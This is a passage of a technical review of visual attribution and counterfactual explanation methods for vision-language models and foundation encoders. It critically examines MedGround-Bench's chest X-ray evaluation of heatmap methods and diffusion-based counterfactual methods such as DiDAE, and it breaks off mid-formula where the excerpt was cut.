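A heatmap is easier to judge if we know beforehand which part of the picture decides the model's answer. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that part by editing chest X-rays and checking when the answer changed. They then used the results to grade 11 attribution methods.

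### Editing the finding out of the X-ray

Xiong and colleagues built their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, from three public datasets (ImaGenome, VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR) in which boxes mark where a finding, such as a collapsed lobe, is visible. They turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", for a total of 6,170. Since the questions cover only marked findings, the right answer is apparently always "yes".

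Let $B$ be the marked region, $g$ the model's answer, $x^{B}$ the X-ray with $B$ repainted, and $x^{\bar B}$ the X-ray with everything except $B$ repainted. A question counts for a given model only if

$$g(x) = \text{yes}, \qquad g(x^{B}) = \text{no}, \qquad g(x^{\bar B}) = \text{yes}.$$

RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repaints the marked region with the instruction to show no sign of the finding. It also repaints the area outside the region in two separate versions, one with the same instruction and one with "No abnormality", and the tested model must keep its original answer for both. These counterfactual images are used here to check heatmaps, not as explanations themselves.

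Xiong and colleagues ran six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters in two modes, one where the model answers yes or no directly and one where it reasons step by step. Only about 5% of the combinations of model and question passed all the checks, leaving 1,880 samples in direct mode and 2,060 in reasoning mode. More than half of these 3,940 samples come from two medically trained models, MedGemma-4B and MedGemma1.5-4B.

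In direct mode, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% also passed the editing checks. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything would produce this pattern. If Xiong and colleagues had graded heatmaps against the boxes for all correct answers, as localisation benchmarks do, most of the boxed regions would have had no demonstrated effect on the answer.

### Eleven methods and a box around everything

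The references are boxes, so Xiong and colleagues converted the heatmaps to boxes too. They kept the brightest 10% of a heatmap's non-zero pixels, grouped the pixels that touch, and drew a box around each group, up to ten boxes per picture. The prompting methods work differently. One asks the model for the coordinates of its evidence, and the other asks it to name the region, which a segmentation model called MedSAM then outlines. These are the results in direct mode, with overlap meaning intersection over union:

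| Method | Family | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | attention | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% | 48.2% | 19.1% |
| Attention rollout | attention | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| LRP | attention | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 22.6% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | gradient | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 39.2% | 99.9% |
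| Grad-CAM | gradient | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 44.8% | 80.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | gradient | 30.5% | 7.4% | 18.3% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 46.4% | 13.5% |
| Prompting | prompting | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Prompting with MedSAM | prompting | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% | 46.6% | 74.6% |
| Occlusion | perturbation | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
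| RISE | perturbation | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% | 50.4% | 24.2% |
| MedFocus (Xiong and colleagues) | perturbation | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% | 80.1% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 existing methods reliably identifies the evidence. Gradient-weighted attention, the best of them on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, seems to have reached its score by drawing a box around the whole picture. Such a box contains the entire reference, so its recall is 100%, and its precision and overlap both equal the share of the picture that the reference covers. Gradient-weighted attention has this combination of 100% recall and equal precision and overlap on all three datasets.

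Its scores are therefore what a method would get for marking the whole picture: 39.2% on ImaGenome, 7.7% on VinDR-CXR and 22.7% on PadChest-GR. The other ten existing methods all score lower on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. On VinDR-CXR, where the references are much smaller, five of them score higher, and occlusion scores highest.

The whole-picture boxes may come from heatmaps that mark only a small part of the picture, because a thin strand of bright pixels running from one corner to the opposite one gets a box covering the entire picture. The overlap scores therefore depend heavily on how heatmaps are converted to boxes. Results from a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, also suggest this. Grad-CAM's overlap on ImaGenome was only 8.9% with that model, but its precision was 42.2%, close to the 44.8% in the table. Almost all the difference was in recall, which was 11% instead of 81%, so the boxes had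 mainly become smaller.

Precision depends less on the size of the boxes. Dividing each method's precision by the reference's share of the picture gives the following ratios, where 1 is chance:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| RISE | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Single attention head | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
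| Grad-CAM | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| LRP | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Attention rollout | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

This ranking is rather different. Occlusion, the oldest method in the test, does better than MedFocus on two of the three datasets. Integrated Gradients ranks near the bottom by overlap on ImaGenome but is clearly above chance on the other two. Grad-CAM is only slightly above chance except on VinDR-CXR, and attention rollout puts most of its marks in the wrong place. The ratios somewhat overstate how well every method does, because a heatmap that favoured the middle of the picture, where the lungs are, would also beat chance.

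### Large references and tuned thresholds

Keeping only the brightest 10% of pixels limits the overlap to a low value when the reference is large. Suppose a heatmap has no zeros, its brightest 10% of pixels all lie inside a reference covering 39.2% of the picture, and the boxes add no extra area. The overlap is then 10/39.2, or about 26%, whereas marking the whole picture would score 39.2%.

Xiong and colleagues checked whether the fixed threshold had put the older methods at a disadvantage. For three of these methods, they chose the threshold that gave the best overlap for each model on 144 held-out questions. This raised the average score across all datasets from 13.2% to 26.4% for Integrated Gradients, from 14.0% to 25.3% for the single attention head and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. MedFocus, which needs no threshold, scored 37.9%.

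The tuned methods only match a box around the whole picture, which would score about 26.3% on the same average. Tuning for overlap rewards bigger boxes, and the precision of all three methods fell. The tuned results therefore show mostly that overlap with a large box is a poor measure of a heatmap. They don't show that the heatmaps are uninformative, or that the right threshold makes them good.

Overlap with the marked region is also the wrong measure. Repainting the region changes the answer, which shows only that something in it matters, and the model may have relied on a small part. If that part is a shadow covering 5% of the picture and the marked region covers 39%, a heatmap that highlights exactly the shadow has an overlap of 13%.

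The filter also seems to favour large references. Repainting a larger region is more likely to remove whatever the model relied on, and it leaves less background that could change the result of the second check. On ImaGenome, questions whose finding spans more than two anatomical regions make up 28% of the original set and 45% of the samples that passed the filter. Xiong and colleagues present this as evidence that the filter doesn't discard findings spread over several regions. But a method that marks everything also scores better when the references are larger.

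### Occlusion with larger pieces

MedFocus chooses from 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the cardiac silhouette (the outline of the heart), and four pairs, such as both lungs together, instead of computing a heatmap. To find the regions in a new X-ray, the software takes a healthy X-ray in which they are already outlined and calculates how to make it resemble the new one while moving its brightness as little as possible. The outlines move with the brightness. Because disease can add or remove bright tissue, the calculation also lets some brightness appear or vanish. MedSAM then refines the outlines.

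Next, MedFocus blacks out a box around each region $c$ and measures how far the answer's tokens $y_t$ lose probability. For an X-ray $x$ and a question $q$, with $x_{-c}$ for the X-ray without region $c$, the score is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\Big(0,\; \log P(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x_{-c}, q, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens. The region or pair with the largest score is the explanation. If even the best candidate leaves $e^{-\Delta_c}$ at 0.75 or more, MedFocus gives up and returns the whole picture.

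When the answer is one word, this method is the same as Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion, except that it uses logarithms and occludes lungs and hearts instead of small squares. The most successful method in the benchmark therefore relies on the same principle as one that fell below the whole-picture score on two datasets.

The size of the pieces can explain much of the gap. A model might output "yes" as long as a quarter of a diseased lung is visible. Hiding one small patch would then never change the answer, so occlusion would find nothing, even though hiding the whole lung would change it. Xiong and colleagues give the patch size for occlusion and RISE as 8 by 8 pixels, in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. That would make 784 patches, each covering 0.13% of the picture. The reported running times are closer to those expected for an 8 by 8 grid of larger patches, but even those patches would cover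 only 1.6% each.

RISE was also handicapped because Xiong and colleagues used only 64 random masks per picture, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues needed thousands, even on a coarse grid. With 784 patches and evidence spread evenly over 39% of the picture, the sampling noise in a patch's score would be about 1.7 times the effect the score is meant to measure. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well RISE works with a normal number of masks.

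Xiong and colleagues also tried other ways of cutting up the X-ray while still blacking out boxes, which is the most direct evidence that the pieces matter:

| Source of the regions | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transported outlines, refined by MedSAM (MedFocus) | 37.9% | 45.4% | 77.7% |
| MedSAM3, medical segmentation | 33.5% | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| SAM3, general segmentation | 30.9% | 38.8% | 79.1% |
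| Grounding DINO, general object detection | 27.7% | 27.7% | 99.8% |
| RadZero, X-ray segmentation | 7.0% | 59.7% | 9.3% |

The principle is the same in every row, but the overlap ranges from 7% to 38%. With Grounding DINO's regions, the method again boxes nearly everything.

But some of the advantage of anatomical regions may come from the reference boxes. MedFocus takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome's vocabulary, so on that dataset the regions it can choose resemble the boxes it has to match. On VinDR-CXR, where the reference boxes are much smaller, its overlap is 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary occlusion. MedFocus also picks the lungs most of the time, because most of the questions concern them. A useful control would box both lungs in every X-ray without consulting the model. Xiong and colleagues report no such control, so we can't tell how much of the 54.3% on ImaGenome comes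 just from locating the lungs.

They do report a control for the effect of blacking out parts of an image. On a subset of samples, the original answer had an average probability of 0.22 when the region chosen by MedFocus was hidden and 0.57 when a box of the same size elsewhere was hidden, so the chosen region clearly matters. The 0.57 figure also suggests that a black box lowers the model's confidence wherever it is placed, which adds noise to every method of this type.

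So the poor results for occlusion and RISE seem to be due more to which pieces of the image they hide than to the principle of hiding pieces and measuring how the output changes. The benchmark results don't suggest a similar explanation for attention rollout and LRP. Their marks fell inside the reference less often than random marks would, even after Xiong and colleagues had picked the best layer or head for each method.

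### Answers with reasoning

In reasoning mode, where Xiong and colleagues explain the probability of the whole generated text, many methods did substantially worse. Grad-CAM++, for example, fell from 30.5% overlap to 23.7% on ImaGenome. Xiong and colleagues say that MedFocus holds up, and on ImaGenome it fell only from 54.3% to 53.0%. But averaging their results for the individual models, weighted by number of samples, gives a fall from 14.9% to 10.4% on VinDR-CXR and from 33.0% to about 27% on PadChest-GR.

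Because the two modes went through the filter separately, they contain different samples, and some of the fall may come from smaller references or a different mix of models. The target score is a more basic problem, because the edits establish which region decides the final "yes", while the heatmap explains every word of the reasoning. In one example, about metal hardware from an operation, a model first describes the picture as a chest X-ray and then discusses the ribs and breastbone. A correct heatmap for that text would mark those areas too, and the benchmark would count them as errors.

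Explaining only the final word has the opposite drawback. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that visual evidence often reaches the answer indirectly, by affecting words in the reasoning that then affect later words. Its method, VTRACE, assigns a weight to each direct link between two tokens, multiplies the weights along every chain of links and adds up all the chains. In one example, where the answer should depend on an officer's cap, direct links alone ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest chain moved it up to 51st, and adding up all the chains put it 2nd. This is only one picture, and nobody edited out the cap to confirm that it decided the answer. The example still shows how a method that worked on classifiers, which generate no words between picture and output, could miss evidence in a reasoning model.

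Xiong and colleagues also found that MedFocus rarely falls back on the whole picture in reasoning mode. They suggest that reasoning makes the models engage more consistently with anatomy. The length of the answers alone may explain the result, because $\Delta_c$ adds up losses over all the tokens and never subtracts gains. MedFocus falls back only when $\Delta_c$ is at most 0.29, and 100 tokens that each lose 0.003 bring it to 0.3.

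### The missing classifier

MedGround-Bench comes closest to directly testing the classic methods on generative models. However, it covers only yes/no questions about a single type of medical image, and only fairly small open models. It excludes wrong answers, which users most need explained. Xiong and colleagues also did not include search methods such as EAGLE and TRACE.

The main gap in the evidence on transfer is that nobody ran the same test on an image classifier. Xiong and colleagues write that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, popular methods for classifiers, perform poorly on vision-language models, but the methods might have done just as badly on a classifier trained to detect the same findings. There is a little evidence of this for Integrated Gradients. In Cedro and Chlebus's tests on classifiers for collapsed lungs, its brightest pixels fell inside the doctor's outline 1.3 to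 2.3 times as often as chance, and its ratios in MedGround-Bench are 1.2 to 2.0. The two studies measured different things, and Cedro and Chlebus did not edit the images to check that the outlined area mattered. Still, the similar ratios do not support the idea that Integrated Gradients works much worse on generative models than on classifiers.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers can replace the yes/no answer with a classifier's score for "pneumothorax" and keep the same boxes, edits and attribution methods.

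### Random weights

Parameter randomisation replaces what a model has learned with random numbers. The right answer is again known, though modest: the heatmap should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods produce heatmaps that, like an edge detector's output, depend on neither the model nor its training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that fail. Selvaraju and colleagues' viewers had been best at naming the object when shown heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, so a heatmap can help people recognise an object and still reveal little about the network.

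Adebayo and colleagues proposed a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels. A network trained this way on handwritten digits can only guess. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that when such a network was shown a zero, many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps for its answer. Only two methods fully passed both tests. Retraining a foundation model on shuffled data would be prohibitively expensive, whereas replacing its parameters takes almost no computation.

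Few checks of this kind have been published for multimodal models. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) reports one on CLIP for a new method it introduces. The method adds noise to the vectors inside an encoder and learns how much can be added at each position before the image and caption stop matching. Positions where a little noise breaks the match get high scores. The method can score both the words of the caption and the parts of the image. Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP layer by layer, starting from the output, and report a pass because the scores for both pixels and words changed.

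The verdict rests on example heatmaps, although Adebayo and colleagues had warned that visual assessment alone can mislead. A pass is also unsurprising because the method learns its noise levels afresh from each model it is given. The older methods, Grad-CAM, RISE and relevance propagation, needed the check more. Wang and colleagues compared their method with these in other tests, but did not randomise CLIP for them.

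Random-weight controls can also be run on large generative models. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports one on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, though it tests a measure of how closely image and text vectors line up inside the model, not heatmaps. With random weights, the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped to 12–24%, where guessing gives 20%. The alignment measure, computed on noise instead of real pictures, fell from 0.75–0.99 to 0.62–0.74. The paper concludes from this drop that the inflated values on noise come from the trained weights and are not a general property of the architecture.

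The same control for heatmaps would require one extra heatmap per picture, since a randomised model still assigns a probability to a fixed answer. Researchers could also randomise the language model and leave the vision encoder intact. If the heatmap for "Pomeranian" still outlined the dog, the outline would come from the encoder and would not show how the language model chose the word.

Results from image-only models suggest that the measure of similarity should be chosen with care. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, on a vision transformer, the heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of almost 1 for both RISE and a gradient-based version of attention rollout, although the ranking of the patches had changed. Smooth heatmaps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) rank three patches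 in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a related finding that similarity can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives randomisation. A method may therefore fail the check by one measure and pass by another, so a result is hard to interpret unless the measure is reported.

Cedro and Chlebus tested heatmaps for pretrained vision transformers on photographs of pets. Randomising the models' layers generally changed the heatmaps a great deal, but scrambling the picture's pixels instead changed most gradient-based heatmaps only slightly. A heatmap can evidently be sensitive to a model's parameters and still respond only weakly to what the picture shows.

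### Pictures built for the purpose

Artificial pictures avoid the need to edit real ones. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them, so they knew which objects each question was about. They compared ten explanation methods on a small network built for this task, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier comparisons. Like current multimodal models, the network combines a picture with a question, but it is not a foundation model.

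Researchers can be more certain of the right answer when they plant a cue and train the model to react to it. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that attention heatmaps for vision-language models concentrate on such a cue when it is a small patch and spread out when it is blended into the whole picture. This is encouraging for attention maps, but a cue strong enough to control the output is the easiest kind of evidence to find.

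Tables may be a better testing ground for generative models. *ViTaB-A* (2026) gives models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asks which cells support that answer. This tests what the models cite, but a model can name the right cells without having used them. Researchers could also use the same tables to test heatmaps, because the supporting cells are known and have sharp borders. Changing the number in one cell would show whether the answer depends on it.

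## Counterfactual images for classifiers built on foundation encoders

Xiong and colleagues knew which part of an X-ray to repaint because a box already marked the finding. A counterfactual method has to search without a box for a change that flips the classifier's decision, and the changed image serves as the explanation.

### Denoising towards another class

Many recent methods search with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, first add noise to the photograph $x$:

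$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so the photograph gradually disappears. The full schedule has 200 steps, but the method stops adding noise at step 100 because a half-noised photograph still constrains the result.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. At each one, the method shifts the result in the direction

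$$g = C_c\,\frac{\nabla \log p(c' \mid \hat{x})}{\lVert \nabla \log p(c' \mid \hat{x})\rVert} \;-\; C_d\,\frac{\nabla d(x, \hat{x})}{\lVert \nabla d(x, \hat{x})\rVert},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the current estimate of the clean picture, $p(c' \mid \hat{x})$ the classifier's probability for the new class, and $d$ the sum of absolute pixel differences. The first term pushes the picture towards the new class, and the second pulls it back towards the original. Because both gradients have length 1, the same weights (0.1 and 0.15) work for different photographs and classifiers. The diffusion model had no class labels in training, so anything typical of the new class should come from the classifier.

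In one example, mashed potato becomes guacamole while the bowl stays the same. Twenty people judged such images. They found the changes meaningful in 62% of the images and rated 35% of the images realistic.

### Flips that nobody can see

Restricting a generator to believable pictures does not rule out adversarial examples, because a believable photograph with a faint pattern added is still believable. When Augustin and colleagues applied the procedure to a standard transformer classifier, it made hardly any visible change to an image of a ladybug, but the classifier labelled the result a weevil with a probability of 0.99. They attribute this to the gradients of ordinary classifiers, which are noisy and have little to do with features that people recognise.

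Their remedy adds a third model, a robust classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Its gradients correspond better to visible features. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30 degrees from the explained classifier's gradient, the method rotates it until the angle is 30 degrees. Following the resulting gradient still raises the explained classifier's score for the new class.

But the weevil features a viewer now sees may come from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.73% of cases, measured over 100 pictures, and concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the explained classifier alone. After rotation, the direction has a component of $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$ along the explained classifier's gradient and a perpendicular component of 0.5 from the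 robust classifier. Although the first component is larger, the explained classifier's gradient alone produced almost no visible change, so much of what a person sees may come from the smaller component.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie developed two related methods for generating counterfactual images, DiME (2022) and ACE (2023). ACE uses a diffusion model to turn adversarial noise into meaningful changes. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on a classifier for blond hair and trained a second classifier to imitate the first. A change that affects hair should flip both classifiers' predictions. Of the changes that flipped the first classifier's prediction, only 20% of DiME's and 33% of ACE's also flipped the second's, and most of the changes were faint.

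A change that carries over to other classifiers isn't necessarily meaningful, though. SCE, a newer gradient method, scored 96.5% on the same test, often by covering faces with masks and textures. Bender and colleagues point out that a pattern fooling every classifier trained on the same data would also pass.

### A vector has nothing to flip

All these methods need a model decision that they can try to change. An image encoder outputs only a vector, which has 768 numbers in the version of CLIP used here. Nearly any change to the photograph alters this vector, but the new vector doesn't count as a different decision until someone specifies a task.

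The simplest task is a linear probe, which computes

$$P(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

from the encoder's vector $z$ and chooses between two classes by the sign. With CLIP, two candidate captions with vectors $t_A$ and $t_B$ would also do. CLIP prefers the first whenever $(t_A - t_B)\cdot z$ is positive, so they form a probe without any training. One could then search for a realistic change that makes CLIP prefer the other caption. Bender and colleagues train separate image classifiers instead.

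### Changing one coefficient

Their method, Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), edits the encoder's vector rather than the pixels and uses no gradients. It leaves the encoder as it is and describes each vector with a dictionary of directions $v_k$:

$$z \approx \bar{z} + \sum_k c_k v_k,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average vector and the coefficient $c_k$ measures how much of direction $k$ the picture contains. An edit replaces one coefficient with a new value $c'_k$:

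$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k.$$

A diffusion model trained to reconstruct pictures from their vectors then turns $z'$ into a new picture. Since the vector doesn't determine every detail, the method also finds the noise from which the diffusion model would have generated the original photograph. Reusing that noise carries pose, layout and texture over to the new picture.

DiDAE sets the size of the edit by changing the coefficient to the largest or smallest value found in a set of validation images, depending on the probe. To explain a classifier that doesn't use the encoder, DiDAE first fits a probe that imitates the classifier.

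Suppose a photograph has a probe score of 2, where positive means "not blond", and each unit along a "blond hair" direction lowers the score by 0.5. Reaching the boundary takes 4 units. If the coefficient is 0 and its observed maximum is 5, the edit raises it to 5 and the score drops to −0.5, so the probe now classifies the photograph as "blond". With a maximum of 3, the score would only drop to 0.5 and the classification would not change.

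*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an earlier version of DiDAE, which moved the vector far enough to reverse the probe's score exactly. If a direction lowers the score by only 0.01 per unit, lowering it by 4 takes 400 units, which is far outside the range of the data. Any direction that affects the score even slightly could therefore produce a flip. Limiting the edit to the range observed in the data fixes this.

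However, moving to the end of the range changes the image more than is needed to flip the class. In the example, 4 units would have reached the boundary. Bender and colleagues deliberately don't score closeness to the original, because many tiny changes can count as close without being informative to the user. Their counterfactuals change few things but change each one substantially.

### Three dictionaries and six datasets

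With labelled pictures, DiDAE finds directions whose coefficients match the labels as closely as possible. If $Z$ holds the pictures' vectors with the average subtracted, $S$ the labels and $\Omega$ the directions, the task is

$$\min_{\Omega}\, \lVert Z\Omega - S \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega^{\top}\Omega = I,$$

known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The constraint keeps the directions at right angles to one another.

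Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no labels. It orders directions by how much the vectors vary along them, and these directions may not match anything a person would name. On a dataset of grey squares, SVD separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions.

A sparse autoencoder also works without labels. It can learn more directions than the vector has numbers, but it uses only a few of them for any one picture. Bender and colleagues reuse one for CLIP that has 6,144 directions for a 768-number vector.

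They tested DiDAE on six datasets, each with a cue that can mislead a classifier:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Encoder | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | brightness of a square | background brightness | small network trained on the task's factors | Procrustes, SVD |
| CelebA-Blond | blond hair | sex | CLIP | Procrustes |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in tissue | hospital | PLIP, a pathology encoder | sparse autoencoder |
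| Sparse Numbers | whether 128 appears | whether 713 appears | small network trained on the numbers | sparse autoencoder |
| NICO++ | crocodile or lizard | surroundings | CLIP | sparse autoencoder |
| ImageNet | two pairs of vehicles | rail tracks, water jets | CLIP | sparse autoencoder |

Bender and colleagues claim that DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than the state of the art. That figure comes from Square, where DiDAE made 47.8 pictures per second and SCE made about 0.02, but the encoder for Square isn't a foundation model. DiDAE was roughly 700 times faster than SCE on faces and 17 times faster on tissue. FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, was slightly faster than DiDAE on tissue, at 0.43 pictures per second against 0.35.

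### What Gain measures

The main measure of quality is called Gain. Let $A$ be a classifier's average accuracy over groups, such as blond men, blond women, other men and other women, with each group counting equally. Then

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}} \times 100.$$

Gain is the percentage of the remaining error that a repair removes, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% and a rise from 96% to 98% both give a Gain of 50.

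The repair retrains the classifier on some of the counterfactuals that changed its prediction. A teacher selects those in which only the misleading cue changed, such as an image where a woman has become a man but the hair colour is the same. These go into the training data with their original label. In most of the experiments, the teacher is another classifier, trained on data without the misleading correlation.

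In the table below, "flips" is the percentage of photographs for which a method's best attempt changed the predictions of both the classifier and its separately trained imitation. DAE is an older method that doesn't use gradients and simultaneously changes everything the classifier relies on.

| Method | Square, flips | Square, Gain | Faces, flips | Faces, Gain | Tissue, flips | Tissue, Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
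| DAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 12.5 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 69.1 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 49.5 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 66.3 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 34.6 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 35.5 | 58.3 | 35.0 |

Bender and colleagues trust Gain most because they think training on adversarial changes doesn't improve the classifier. But Gain depends little on how often a method succeeds in explaining an image. DiME produced a convincing flip for only 8% of the squares, yet its Gain there was close to DiDAE's. On tissue images it flipped six times as many, but the classifier was slightly worse after repair. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable images can be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

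Gain measures whether the pictures are useful for training, not whether they correctly show why the classifier made its decision. Photographs of blond men would probably help a classifier that confuses blond hair with being female, even if they were made without using that classifier. Gain also depends on the teacher. On faces, it fell from 32.7 to 20.9 when people gave one label to each direction instead of a classifier judging every picture.

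The comparison on faces favours DiDAE because its dictionary there has two labelled directions, blond hair (the correct feature) and sex (the misleading cue). DiDAE therefore starts with the only two relevant features, while the gradient methods have to find them. The tissue comparison is fairer because that dictionary used no labels, but DiDAE's Gain of 35.0 varied by about 10 points between runs, and SCE had only one run.

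### An empty railway track

The clearest attempt to discover an unknown cue used two ImageNet classes, freight car and passenger car. The classifier was a linear probe on DINOv3, an image-only encoder.

Bender and colleagues first approximated the probe using a few of the 6,144 directions in CLIP's dictionary. For each picture and direction, they checked whether changing that direction's coefficient should flip the approximation's answer. If so, they generated the edited picture and ran the real probe on it. They counted a flip as verified only if the real probe changed its answer and the coefficient had moved the right way when CLIP encoded the new picture.

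A direction labelled "bin" came first. It changed the body of the car, so it counted as legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Researchers already knew about the graffiti but not the tracks. One round of retraining against the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6.

This improvement is very small in absolute terms. The original probe misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting only the freight car would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 percentage points, and correcting only the passenger car would raise it by 1.5. Either gain would be larger than the whole reported improvement.

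The pictures also make it hard to tell what caused the flips. Editing the "tracks" direction often changes the whole scene to a view along the tracks. Sometimes no car is left in the picture, and the probe classifies the empty track as a freight car. A picture without a car belongs to neither class, so this result may reflect the class the probe defaults to without its usual evidence. A test of whether the tracks matter would have to change them while keeping the same passenger car in view.

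In a second test, where the correct answer was known, Bender and colleagues kept only training pictures of fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. They used one direction of the dictionary to select these pictures, and the ranking put that same direction first. This shows that the procedure can find a cue that matches a dictionary direction, but not how well it finds a cue spread over several directions.

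The test also shows how much the generated pictures matter. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the imitation probe for 444 pictures, but only 92 of those flips passed verification. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 passed. Ranking directions by their effect on the vector alone would have put "hertfordshire" second.

### How much of this explains the encoder?

Bender and colleagues say that DiDAE can explain the foundation model itself as well as the classifiers attached to it. Without a classifier, DiDAE can still change a coefficient and show the resulting picture, which helps people inspect the encoder by seeing what a direction represents. But the encoder makes no decision, so the picture isn't a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense.

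The decisions that flipped in these tests were image classifiers' choices between classes. In the table above, the classifier was a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and for faces CLIP supplied only the space in which DiDAE made its edits. The freight-car classifier used DINOv3, but DiDAE again made its edits in CLIP's space. Only supporting experiments tested a classifier that uses the same foundation encoder DiDAE edits in. That classifier was a CLIP probe for blond hair, and the Gain was 70.6. In an earlier test with a CLIP probe on the same task, Bender and Morik reported a Gain of 38.5 for DiDAE and 31.5 for ACE, a much smaller lead than the difference in speed.

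The picture generator can also add changes of its own. If it has learned from celebrity photographs that blond hair usually comes with make-up, an edit to hair colour might add lipstick. The viewer couldn't tell whether the encoder's direction mixes hair colour with make-up or the generator added the lipstick on its own. Verification checks that the chosen coefficient changed, but it doesn't require the others to stay the same.

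Bender and colleagues also varied the image generation step in their experiments on faces. Recovering the original photograph's noise in a different way lowered the Gain from 32.7 to 21.3, and using a different generator lowered it to 18.3. These are single runs, but the classifier was the same in each, so a considerable part of the result depends on how the image is generated.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that each concept is stored in a single direction. Removing the misleading direction from CLIP's vectors gave a Gain of only 22.6 on faces, compared with 70.6 for retraining on counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues attribute this to foundation models storing a concept redundantly, in several directions. If so, changing one coefficient leaves traces of the old value elsewhere in the vector, and the generator has to produce one image from conflicting information.

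These tests use text only to name some directions automatically, and those names can mislead, as "bin" did. Bender and colleagues say the method would work on text embeddings given a suitable decoder, but they leave that to future work. So far, DiDAE has extended counterfactuals to new ways of representing images, but the task is still image classification, without the questions and free-text answers of a generative model.

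### Explaining a photograph in words

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) expresses the change in words, so it doesn't need an image generator. The classifier, which labels photographs as private or public, is a linear layer on OmniBind, an encoder that maps images, text and other modalities into a shared space.

Their method, DeX, first has a vision-language model describe the photograph and a language model reduce the description to tags, such as "man", "woman" and "romantic moment". It then tries every combination of up to three tags. Eight tags give 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 combinations. For each one, it computes

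$$e = E_T(\text{text with the concept}) - E_T(\text{neutral text}), \qquad \hat{z} = z - \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert},$$

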